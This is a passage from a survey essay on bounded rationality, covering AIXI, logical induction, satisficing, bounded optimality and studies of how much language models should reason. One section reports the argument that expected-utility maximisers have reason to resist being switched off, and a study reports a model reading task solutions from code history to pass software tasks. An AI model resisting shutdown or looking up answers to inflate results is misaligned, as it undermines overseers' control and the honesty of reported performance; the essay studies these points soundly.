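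Solomonoff admitted that his method of prediction was uncomputable, but thought it could still serve as a "gold standard". *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) challenges this defence. The weight of a hypothesis depends on which programming language we use to measure its length. Defenders reply that the choice hardly matters, since predictions based on different languages converge as the data accumulate. They answer the charge of uncomputability by pointing to computable approximations. But these approximations do not always converge, so anyone who relies on them can no longer appeal to convergence to show that the choice of language hardly matters.

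### A version with limits

Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXItl, which considers programs that are possible agents rather than possible environments. Each program may be up to l bits long and run for up to t steps per cycle.

1. Before its first cycle, AIXItl checks every possible proof up to a fixed length. It keeps the programs that it can prove never overestimate their expected reward.
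2. It discards any of these programs that are longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs all the others for up to t steps. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward to expect. If a program does not finish in time, its estimate counts as zero.
4. AIXItl performs the action that comes with the highest estimate.

There are about 2ˡ programs to run, so the number of steps per cycle grows as t × 2ˡ. With a limit of 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of ordinary text, there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 1.07 × 10³⁰¹, programs. Even if each ran for only one step, a single cycle would take about 10¹⁸¹ times as many operations as Lloyd estimates the universe can have performed in its history. The search for proofs would typically take even more, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

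Hutter proved that AIXItl is at least as good as any program within the limits, if we judge programs by their provable estimates. AIXItl therefore ignores a program that chooses well if it cannot prove that the program's estimates are safe. It may also switch programs in the middle of a task, which Hutter compares to continuing another player's game of chess.

The limits l and t apply to the programs that AIXItl compares, not to AIXItl itself. An agent with only t steps per cycle could not run it. So AIXItl is finite, but it does not specify how an agent with a given amount of computing power should use that power.

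### Agents inside their world

AIXI has another problem, which faster computers would not solve. It is uncomputable and considers only computable environments, so none of the environments it considers can contain it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with a character called Alexei, who is playing a video game. He observes the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold every game he might be playing in his mind, and since he is not in any of them, he never has to think about himself.

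Emmy, like every real agent, lives in the world she is trying to change. Her mind is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold even one fully detailed and accurate model of it. Bayesian reasoners usually start with a list of possible worlds and rule out those that conflict with their observations, but the true world is not on any list she could hold. She is also made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so she may be able to alter her own mind, and would have to judge whether the change was an improvement.

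Living inside the world also makes it harder to say what it means to choose. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. It knows its own program, which searches for proofs about what each choice would lead to. It takes the $5 if it proves that doing so leads to more money, and otherwise it takes the $10. The agent seems certain to end up with $10, unless it can prove the sentence S: "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing."

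1. If the agent finds a proof of S, it takes the $5.
2. Both parts of S are then true. The agent gets $5. It does not take the $10, and in standard logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this too, because it knows its own program.
4. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, any suitable formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.

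With enough time to search for proofs, the agent finds a proof of S and takes the $5, but with less time it would have taken the $10. Demski and Garrabrant admit that making the $10 the default helped produce this result. Still, the example is awkward for the view that an agent inside its world needs only to draw more inferences to be ideal.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Alexander Meulemans and colleagues extended AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations, which lets an agent treat itself as part of the world. But these agents still start from Solomonoff's weights over all programs, so they are no closer to being finite.

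### Prices on logical sentences

An agent that cannot finish every calculation needs reasonable credences about the results. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for these credences that weakens the rule against Dutch books, which requires that no set of bets could exploit the agent. The paper treats credences like prices in a stock market and requires only that no efficient trading strategy can exploit them without limit.

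1. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 on each sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price represents the reasoner's credence.
2. A slow process publishes theorems. On day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
3. Traders buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. A trader is a strategy that sets each day's orders from the prices so far. An efficient trader takes polynomial time to work out its orders for day n.
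4. To value a trader's shares, we consider every way of making sentences true or false that the published theorems do not yet rule out by the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". Each gives a possible value for what the trader has gained or lost.
5. A trader exploits the market if these possible values never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

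Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader can never lose more than the $4.50 it spent in the first nine days, because every share is worth $1 from then on. The trader is $50 ahead after 100 days and $500 ahead after 1,000, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit without knowing whether any particular sentence is true. Suppose it buys ten shares in p at 20 cents and ten in q at 30 cents, for $5 altogether. If the process then publishes "p or q", at least one set of shares must be worth $10, even if nobody ever proves p or q separately. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only when someone proved a sentence would predict what is provable rather than what is true.

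Garrabrant and colleagues also require that a trader's orders change smoothly with prices. Otherwise no price would be stable for the sentence "This sentence's price is below 50 cents". At any price below 50 cents the sentence would be true and traders would buy it, and at 50 cents or more it would be false and they would sell. If orders change smoothly, a trader who buys at one price and sells at a higher one does neither at some price between the two.

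They then give an algorithm that meets the standard. Each day it combines a growing collection of efficient traders, each with a limited budget, into a single trader, then searches by brute force for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever sentences are true. Since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … never exceeds 1, the combined trader can never gain more than $1 in total. If any efficient trader could exploit the prices, the combined trader could too, so no efficient trader can.

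### What logical induction guarantees, and when

Each price converges to a fixed value, because a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high if the price kept moving up and down. These limits are fully coherent, with every theorem at a credence of 1 and every contradiction at 0.

A logical inductor can also recognise patterns before anyone proves the individual cases. Suppose an efficient program generates one theorem a day, and the proofs quickly become too long for the publishing process to keep up with. The inductor's credence in each theorem on its day still approaches 1 as the days pass. And if nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, the inductor learns to assign about 10 per cent credence to a particular distant digit being a 7. Good mathematicians also judge conjectures by patterns long before they have proofs.

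However, none of this has to happen by any particular date. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price will stay above, say, 99 cents. If an algorithm could do this for every such threshold, we could use it to determine whether any given sentence was provable. We would search for a proof, and also for a threshold that the price was below at some point after the calculated day. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1. But Church showed that no algorithm can determine, for every sentence, whether it is provable.

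The standard also does not restrict the prices on any finite number of days. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its first billion days of prices are replaced with nonsense. During that time, it could assign probability 1 to both Goldbach's conjecture and its negation.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It also does not choose what to think about next, and Cherniak considered that choice an essential part of making inferences.

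### Learning which advice to trust

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) moves from belief to action. Its agent faces a series of decisions. In each, it chooses an option, estimates the reward, and then receives one between 0 and 1. It can take advice from hypotheses, which are rules that recommend an option and promise a certain reward.

The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed the rewards it receives, on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent estimates, the agent must have good grounds for rejecting it. The agent must take the actions the hypothesis recommends often enough to find that the rewards fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

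In one of their examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between a known payment x and a distant binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. Both the digit and x change each time. One hypothesis recommends the payment and promises x. Following it always earns x, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another recommends the digit and promises slightly less than ½. If the agent cannot predict the digits, following this hypothesis earns more than promised on average, so the estimate must also approach at least ½. Since the agent must not overestimate, it must earn whichever is larger, x or ½. It can do this only by learning to take the payment when x is above ½ and the digit when x is below ½.

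The theory also handles choices that lead a logically omniscient agent into contradiction. Suppose option A gives a reward of ½, while option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A and nothing if it chooses B. An agent that knew it would choose A would also know that B gave more, so it would choose B, contradicting what it knew. Under the theory, the agent learns to choose A, because it always receives ½ when it follows a hypothesis that recommends A and predicts that reward.

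Such an agent can need surprisingly little computing time. Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction among the hypotheses for each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, though small allowances let them bid again later. The agent's computing time needs to grow only slightly faster than that of its hypotheses, whereas AIXItl multiplies the time by 2ˡ.

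The guarantees again apply only in the long run, and the agent considers only the reward from its present decision and ignores the effect on later ones. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could in practice give us the odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture. They compare their approach with bounded optimality, which requires the best program a given machine can run and is generally harder to achieve.

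### Applying to a finite agent and predicting one

Cherniak wanted a theory of rationality that finite agents could satisfy and that observers could use to predict their behaviour. The four models meet the first requirement better than the second.

| Model | Can a finite agent satisfy it? | Does it predict what a given agent will do next? |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No | No, because nobody can calculate AIXI's choice |
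| AIXItl | Only in principle | No, because a real agent cannot compare 2ˡ programs |
| Logical induction | Yes, but the known algorithm is far too slow to use | No, because it allows any credences for any finite time |
| Bounded inductive rationality | Yes, at little more than the cost of its hypotheses | No, because it restricts only long-run results |

Even if Holmes knew that his opponent's credences would be coherent in the limit, he could not tell whether she would run to the photograph when she heard the word "fire", because she might not yet have learned that fire destroys photographs. Cherniak's conditions alone do not predict her next step either, but once Holmes knows which inferences she finds easy, they give him good reason to expect her to infer within the next minute that the photograph is in danger.

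The models can still serve as accounts of good reasoning despite this. Garrabrant and colleagues compare theirs, logical induction, to Solomonoff's theory, which is uncomputable but uses the same basic idea as many practical methods that combine the predictions of several experts. However, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that logical induction gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task. A theory that did so could predict the results of some machine-learning experiments, making them unnecessary.

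### Will capable AI systems maximise expected utility?

Some writers on AI risk have argued that ideal models will describe AI systems better as the systems become more capable. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems able to improve themselves would try to become rational in the economist's sense. Eliezer Yudkowsky later argued that sufficiently optimised agents will at least look coherent to human beings. The usual argument is:

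1. An agent that does not act as if it were maximising expected utility is open to certain losses, for example from a money pump.
2. A capable agent will avoid certain losses, either because it notices them or because training removes the behaviour that causes them.
3. So a capable agent will act as if it were maximising expected utility.

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) argues against the first premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, one of the results people often cite to support that premise, applies only to agents whose preferences meet its conditions. It does not show that other agents will lose anything.

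Thornley focuses on completeness, the condition that an agent can rank any two options. Suppose an agent has no preference between a week in Rome and a week in Oslo, and would still have none if the Rome trip cost €10 more. The agent has not ranked the two trips. If it were indifferent between them, it would prefer Oslo once Rome cost €10 more. A dealer might persuade it to trade the cheaper Rome trip for Oslo, and then Oslo for the more expensive Rome trip, leaving it €10 worse off.

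The agent can protect itself by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. It has given up the cheaper Rome trip, so it refuses the more expensive one and goes to Oslo, avoiding the loss without ever ranking the cities. A defender of the argument can reply that the agent now behaves as if it preferred Oslo to the more expensive Rome trip. Even so, the agent did not need a complete ranking in advance, contrary to what the first premise implies. The rule requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, so one with limited memory may still lose the €10 occasionally.

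Rohin Shah raised a different problem in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). If an agent can assign utility to whole histories of the world, then any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a function that assigns 1 to the history in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to every other history. The conclusion that an agent maximises utility therefore predicts nothing about its behaviour unless we also know something about what it values.

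Cherniak's work casts doubt mainly on the second premise, since an agent that cannot find all its inconsistencies cannot prevent every possible loss. It also doesn't need to, because training and competition can penalise only the losses that actually occur, and somebody first has to find the bets that cause them. Logical induction allows for this by considering only traders whose strategies can be computed efficiently.

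The agents that Oesterheld and colleagues describe also avoid exploitation without being built to maximise expected utility. If an option always guarantees a certain payoff, these agents learn to earn at least that much on average, so they avoid Dutch books in the long run. They still maximise expected utility where this is feasible. But Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether stronger versions of their conditions could guarantee the kind of coherence that logical inductors reach.

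On a minimal-rationality view, more capable systems will remove more of their incoherences, but mainly those that are easy to find and harmful to keep. An AI system that runs a delivery company, for example, will soon stop paying twice for the same fuel. But it may promise a thousand customers delivery times that no set of routes could meet, because checking whether all the promises can be kept together is a very hard problem. A faster computer would help, but the company might also take on more customers, which would make the problem harder again.

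This view agrees with Yudkowsky's on easy cases, where people will rarely catch a very capable system in a mistake, but differs from it when conflicts are hard to find. If the system is only minimally rational, an opponent with more computing power should still be able to exploit it, and so should someone who compares its choices in widely separated situations. Researchers who measure the coherence of language models could test this by varying how hard the conflicts are to detect.

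The dispute matters for safety because an agent that maximises expected utility usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can do little for its goals afterwards. Thornley has proposed deliberately leaving a gap in agents' preferences by training them to have no preference between outcomes in which people switch them off at different times. Accidental incoherence offers no such protection, because an agent with contradictory beliefs about delivery times may still consistently prefer to stay switched on.

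## How should a finite agent decide how much to think?

Someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year could pick a figure at once or think about it first. If she does think, she needs a method, such as copying a colleague or building a spreadsheet. She could also think about which method to use, and about how long to spend choosing one. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) uses this example to set out a regress. Each level of thinking takes time, so it seems to require its own decision. If she had to deliberate before every decision, she would never save anything.

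Some theorists treat the whole series as one problem with infinitely many levels. That is hardly the problem a finite agent faces, and it may have no sensible solution. Thorstad cites Philippe Mongin's 2000 finding that a solution existed only if the agent's way of deliberating led to the same action whatever the world was like, which would mean ignoring its evidence.

Cherniak met the same regress when he asked how an agent chooses which inferences to make, and he ended it by appealing to learned or inherited mechanisms that involve no reasoning. He added that at some point a person has better things to do than improve her choice of what to think about, especially if an opportunity is about to pass.

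Habits can start and stop an agent's thinking without an infinite series of decisions. But a habit of dithering can do this as well as a sensible one, so we still need to know which habits are good.

### Stopping when an option is good enough

Herbert Simon proposed satisficing, which means deciding what would be good enough and then taking the first option that meets that standard. In Thorstad's example, a conference visitor wants a hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of the venue, has at least three stars, and includes a continental breakfast. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that meets all four conditions. She doesn't have to compare rooms or decide after each one whether it is worth looking further.

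The rule takes little effort to apply because it ignores so much. A room at $149 counts as no worse than one at $1, and no saving can make up for a missing breakfast, even if it would more than cover breakfast elsewhere. She might reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and then book a mediocre one at the top of her price range. If someone showed her both, she would probably change her mind.

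Simon held that behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, so on his view her booking is rational if satisficing was a sensible method. Thorstad judges the method and the choice separately, as he does with inquiry and belief, so he can say that she searched sensibly but booked the wrong room.

She also has to decide how high to set her standards. Simon suggested that people raise them when good options turn up easily and lower them when they don't. This takes little thought, but it does not guarantee that the standards end up at the right level.

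### Simple rules that suit their environment

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues study "fast and frugal" heuristics, which need little effort or information. They call a heuristic ecologically rational when it works well in the environment where someone uses it. For example, a spectator who has heard of Serena Williams but not of her opponent can expect Williams to win, and will usually be right, because winning makes tennis players famous. The same rule would be useless for guessing which of the two was born earlier in the year.

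Simon recommended stopping early because searching takes time and effort. Gigerenzer and Sturm (2012), in *How (far) can rationality be naturalized?*, go further, arguing that in uncertain environments more information and computation are not always better. Suppose a forecaster has the results of only 30 matches and tries to work out how much weight each of 20 facts about the players deserves. With so many weights to set, she will fit some of them to chance patterns in those 30 matches, and her next forecast will be worse. The spectator can't make this mistake. In such cases, thinking less would be better even if thinking took no time or effort.

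People still have to pick the right rule for each task. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011) suggest that this happens in two steps. The task and the person's memory first limit which rules she could apply. She then chooses one based on how much effort she can make and how well each rule seems to fit the task.

The selection sometimes goes wrong, as a well-known puzzle shows. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They could avoid all such mistakes only by checking every quick answer, which would use up the time that quick answers save. Thorstad points out that people tend not to make the mistake when the puzzle uses different numbers, so their habit of trusting the quick answer may be reasonable.

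### Who finds the good rules?

A rule that is easy to use may be hard to find. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, treat finding good heuristics as a computational problem. Their model environment is a list of situations. In each situation some events are present and others absent, and some of the available actions are satisfactory. A heuristic checks a few events in a fixed order and takes the action that goes with the first one it finds, or a default action if it finds none. A toolbox is a set of heuristics plus a rule for selecting among them. Its ecological rationality is

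(situations in which it selects a satisfactory action) ÷ (all situations).

With 10 actions and 40 events, there are about 6 × 10⁸⁶ possible toolboxes. Clever methods can search some enormous collections quickly, but Rich and colleagues prove that finding a toolbox of limited size that reaches a required success rate is at least as hard as any problem in NP. This holds for any fixed rate above zero. It also holds when we know that a suitable toolbox exists, and when the environment changes by only one event, situation or action at a time. Unless P = NP, neither evolution nor learning is guaranteed to find a suitable toolbox in polynomial time.

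People often explain the mind in terms of heuristics rather than exact calculation because heuristics are tractable. If Rich and colleagues are right, that advantage is partly an illusion, because the difficulty now lies in acquiring the heuristics instead of using them. They conclude that evolution does not yet explain how people came to have good heuristics, not that people lack them.

However, the proof is about guarantees across all environments, and evolution doesn't guarantee success, as the number of extinct species shows. Some environments are also easy. If there are only two actions and exactly one is satisfactory in each situation, always taking the action that works more often will succeed at least half the time, and an agent can identify that action just by counting. Rich and colleagues show that the problem can still be intractable in such environments, but this must be because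 the required success rate is higher. A creature that only has to do fairly well may have a much easier search than one that has to do very well.

### What a calculation is worth

Another way to decide how long to think is to ask what the next piece of thinking would be worth. Suppose an agent must choose between option A, which is worth 10, and option B, which is equally likely to be worth 0 or 20. If it chooses now, it can expect 10 from either. If it first works out what B is worth, it can take B when the answer is 20 and A when the answer is 0. It can then expect

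½ × 20 + ½ × 10 = 15.

Working out B's value therefore adds 5, and the agent should do it if it would lose less than 5 by deliberating. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) defines the value of a computation this way, as the expected improvement in the decision minus what the agent loses by deliberating.

Thinking has value here only if it might change the choice. If A were worth 16, working out B's value would raise the expected result by only 2, from 16 to 18. If A were worth 25, thinking would add nothing, however uncertain the agent was about B. A logically omniscient agent would also gain nothing from thinking, because it already knows whatever it could work out.

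The same reasoning can show how high a satisficer should set her standards. Suppose hotel rooms are worth anything from 0 to 100 to the conference visitor, with every value equally likely, and looking at another room costs her 2. If the best room so far is worth 80, the next has a one in five chance of being better, and if it is better, it is better by 10 on average. The expected gain from looking is ⅕ × 10 = 2, equal to the cost, so she should book the first room she finds worth 80 or more. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) cites a more general result from Andrew Caplin and colleagues (2011) that satisficing is the best strategy for certain problems in which information is costly.

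These examples are easy because each involves a single kind of step. But a step can be useless by itself and still be worth taking. Suppose B is worth 20 if two unknown binary digits match and nothing if they don't. Learning one digit adds nothing, because the chance of a match is still one half, but learning both adds 5. An agent that considers one step at a time would never begin, so it has to consider sequences of steps, and the number of possible sequences grows very quickly.

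Calculating the value of thinking is itself thinking, so the regress arises again. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian note that choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than solving the original problem.

### Choosing the program in advance

In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed judging an agent's whole program instead of its individual decisions to think. Let M be a machine, L the set of programs it can run, and E the environments it may face. V(l, M, E) is the expected value of what happens when M runs program l in those environments. A bounded-optimal program is

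l* = argmax V(l, M, E), with l in L,

which means the program in L that gives V its highest value. V includes the effects of delay. A chess program that would find the best move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long loses on time, so it has a low value. And since the formula compares only programs that the machine can run, a real machine can always meet the standard.

One of their examples is a machine that sorts letters and must send each one to a bin before the next arrives. Suppose it can read addresses in three ways, with times and scores taken from another of their examples. The last two columns show the expected score if the next letter always arrives after 8 seconds, and if it is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the first 10 seconds.

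| Procedure | Time needed | Score if it finishes | Next letter after 8 seconds | Next letter at any time up to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |

If letters arrive at regular intervals, the designer should install the slow procedure. If they arrive unpredictably, the medium one is better, and no sequence of the three does better still. In either case, the designer decides in advance how long the machine will think about each letter, so the machine doesn't have to.

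Bounded optimality therefore ends the regress for the machine by leaving the problem to the designer, who is also finite. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2 to the power of about 67 million different programs, and Russell and Subramanian admitted that they were not ready to name the best one for chess. They could construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines. For harder cases they proposed a weaker standard, under which a program must match the best one on sufficiently complex problems when run on a computer faster by some fixed factor.

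### Are people making the best use of their resources?

Lieder and Griffiths apply bounded optimality to the human mind. On their account, the best heuristic for a given brain and situation is the one with the highest value of

(expected value of the result) − (expected cost of the time and mental resources used).

In resource-rational analysis, a researcher describes a problem the mind has to solve, and makes assumptions about which mental operations are available and how much time or other resources each one uses. She then derives the best way to solve the problem with those operations and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, she can revise her assumptions and try again.

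Lieder and Griffiths believe that people do not have to do the maximisation themselves, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good rules for most decisions. This is close to Cherniak's way of ending the regress, but it is open to the same objection as Gigerenzer's toolbox. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that resource rationality only moves the intractable problem from the mind to evolution. Lieder and Griffiths accept part of this, saying that adaptation is also limited and that we should not expect people's heuristics to be perfect.

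Critics can also complain that the method could be used to justify any behaviour. Suppose a woman would gain 5 from knowing what option B is worth. If she doesn't work it out, a researcher can value the effort of thinking at 6, and if she does, the researcher can value it at 4. Anyone who can choose these values afterwards can make every action count as optimal, much as a suitable utility function can make a twitching robot count as a utility maximiser.

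This complaint is fair when the only evidence for a cost is the behaviour it is supposed to explain. But a researcher could measure the cost first, by timing the calculation and asking what the woman would charge for that much of her time. If she would charge 2, she made a mistake by not doing the calculation.

The method can show that people fall short of the best strategy. In one kind of experiment, people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, and try to earn as many points per second as they can. Researchers calculated when it would be best to stop watching and answer, and found that people watch for too long. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

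### A threshold or an optimum?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists both satisficing and minimal rationality as ways of changing the standard of rationality to suit limited agents. But the two theories apply their standards to different things.

| Approach | What it assesses | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | A search among options | It stops at the first option that is good enough. |
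| Ecological rationality | A heuristic in an environment | It succeeds there with little effort. |
| Value of computation | One more piece of thinking | It is worth more than it costs. |
| Bounded optimality | A program on a machine | No other program the machine could run would do better. |
| Resource-rational analysis | A mental strategy | It strikes the best balance between results and mental costs. |
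| Minimal rationality | Whether something has beliefs | It makes some of the useful inferences and attempts some of the appropriate actions. |

Russell and Subramanian describe Cherniak as setting a lower limit on a rational agent's reasoning powers. A man who spends an afternoon choosing a breakfast cereal is far from making the best use of his time, but he clearly has beliefs about cereal. Minimal rationality excludes only extreme cases, such as an agent that deliberates forever and so never acts.

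Cherniak had good reason not to make optimality a condition for having beliefs. If only bounded-optimal agents had beliefs, we could not credit anyone with beliefs until we had compared her mind with every other mind her brain could support. The people who watch moving dots for too long would also have no beliefs. Unlike ideal rationality, bounded optimality is in principle possible for a finite agent, but it is far too strict a condition for having beliefs.

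Cherniak's norm of pragmatic rationality comes closer to an optimum, since it requires an agent to make every useful inference that is feasible. However, two inferences can each be feasible when there isn't time for both, and the norm doesn't specify which one to make. The agent can use the value of computation to choose, at least roughly, by favouring the inference with the greater expected benefit for the time it takes.

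### When does more reasoning help a language model?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose a level of effort. Higher effort usually means more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that developers charge for. Users therefore face the saver's problem, because they have to decide how much the model should reason before they know whether the reasoning will help.

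How much extra reasoning helps depends on the model and the task. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested models on choosing the right meaning of a word in a sentence. Between the lowest and highest reasoning effort, accuracy rose only from 95.0 to 95.6 per cent for GPT-5.5, but from 77.0 to 84.3 per cent for the much weaker GPT-5 Nano. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that extra reasoning still helped with competition mathematics at very high effort, but hardly helped with questions that mostly test recall. For some models, the maximum setting lowered accuracy.

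More reasoning also helps little when a model lacks the evidence it needs. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set 85 visual problems that people find much easier than models do. Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to very high effort multiplied the cost nearly a hundredfold and raised its accuracy from 2.4 to 10.6 per cent. The models failed to get the right information from the image, much as Mia could correct her credences but had not looked at the departure board.

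Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, measured how much effort models waste. They ran eight models on mathematics, science, computer-terminal and software tasks, changing only the effort setting. To isolate waste, they looked at tasks that a model solved at every setting, where extra effort could not improve the result. On these tasks, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On one set of software tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because its average number of steps rose from 15 to 28.

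Turning reasoning off sometimes raised costs. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it cost more than four times as much with no reasoning as at low effort, and took an average of 21.5 steps rather than 5.4. A little reasoning before each step evidently saved many steps.

Higher effort also made GPT-5.6-sol more likely to look up answers. The software tasks came with a history of the code that sometimes contained the solution. The model read the solution there on 16 per cent of tasks at low effort and 75 per cent at very high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at very high effort fell from 77 to 59 per cent. So some of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning came from looking up the answer.

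### Do models think past the right answer?

A model can also reach a correct answer and then abandon it as it keeps reasoning. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy often rises with the length of reasoning and then falls. The fall can occur even when longer reasoning damages no answers, because correct attempts may finish sooner. If three of four attempts at a problem currently have the right answer and two of those three finish, accuracy among the attempts still running drops from 75 to 50 per cent, even though no answer has changed.

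Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, studied six small open models to separate the effect of further reasoning from the effect of easier problems finishing first. Every 512 tokens, they copied the model's reasoning so far and made the copy answer immediately, while the original continued. In all but one of their settings, accuracy among the unfinished attempts fell as reasoning went on, because attempts at easier problems finished first. Answers from the attempts still running had generally stayed the same or improved.

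They then tested whether continuing past a right answer actually does harm. They took 379 points at which a model with 1.5 billion parameters already had the right answer, and let it continue four times from each. Accuracy could only fall, and it fell by just 3.6 percentage points. At 348 of the 379 points, the model kept the right answer all four times.

To decide whether to stop thinking, an agent has to compare how good its answer would be now with how good it would be later. Zhou and colleagues point out that many methods estimate only how good the later answer would be. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of being right if it thinks to the end. It should stop if its present answer has a 75 per cent chance of being right, and continue if that chance is 25 per cent. This comparison is again the value of computation, with accuracy as the gain.

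A model's current answer can also be misleading by itself. Zhou and colleagues inserted a false correction into the reasoning at 90 of the points. The model was right only 32 per cent of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 94 per cent of the time when it could continue reasoning.

A perfect stopping rule would have raised accuracy by only about two percentage points in the two models tested, but it would have used 39 per cent fewer tokens. None of the practical rules tested both improved accuracy and saved tokens. One rule, based on agreement between successive answers, cut the smaller model's tokens by about two fifths but lowered its accuracy from 77.3 to 65.5 per cent.

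*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) gives a very different estimate. It reports that stopping at the best moment would have raised the accuracy of the model Qwen3 from 55.8 to 77.9 per cent on a set of science questions, and from 58.3 to 91.7 per cent on competition mathematics. The science questions are multiple choice, so a model that switches between options may land on the right one by luck, and this would count as a correct answer if it stopped there. Luck is a less likely explanation for the mathematics, where the answers are whole numbers up to 999. The two studies used different models and questions, and the size of the possible gain remains unsettled. In both studies, choosing the best moment to stop requires already knowing the right answer.

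### Can models decide for themselves?

Sun and colleagues let models choose their own effort level after reading a task, but the models did not consistently do better than a random choice. A much simpler policy was to try the lowest effort first and retry at the highest only if the result failed an outside check. This is a form of satisficing, with the check as the standard. For every model on every benchmark, it succeeded at least as often as always using the highest effort. On the terminal tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate rose from 83.0 to 88.6 per cent while its cost fell by 17 per cent, although four of the eight models became more expensive.

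The comparison makes the policy look somewhat better than it is, because the policy allows a second attempt and the fixed setting does not. The policy also needs a reliable check. Software often has tests that a program must pass, but the saver has no quick way to find out whether she has chosen the right figure for her retirement.

The choice becomes harder when several problems share one budget. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems with a single limit on reasoning tokens. The models could see how many points each problem was worth and could answer in any order, but they mostly followed the order in which the problems were listed. The correlation between that order and the order in which they worked was 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation between effort and points was never above 0.11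 on average.

As a result, the models often used their budget badly. When the hardest problems were worth the fewest points, the two strongest models scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower if those problems came first. On the 20-problem exams, all seven models did worse than when each problem had its own equal share of the budget. Telling the models to plan helped them reach more problems, but they still almost entirely ignored the points. Five of the seven were older open models, so the strongest current models may do better.

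Some researchers give the decision to a separate part of the system. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes overthinking as a failure of resource-rational control, and adds a controller that decides whether the model should continue, change direction or stop. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) makes an agent decide explicitly what work to do next. With three leading models on four benchmarks, this agent beat ordinary control in every comparison at the main budgets, and often kept improving after the ordinary agent had levelled off. It also used more of its budget, so some of the gain may come from doing more work rather than choosing it better. Neither design leads to a regress, because no further process deliberates about how long the controller should deliberate.

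Developers can also train a model to stop thinking by habit. Sun and colleagues report that Kimi K3's training penalises attempts that exceed a token budget set for each problem, while Inkling's training penalises every token. The developer then takes the role that Cherniak gave to learning and natural selection. But Sun and colleagues add that this kind of training does not ensure that a higher setting will do better on any given task. Fan and colleagues' exams also suggest that a model can learn how long to work on a given problem without learning which problem to work on.

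## How should the rationality of an AI agent be tested?

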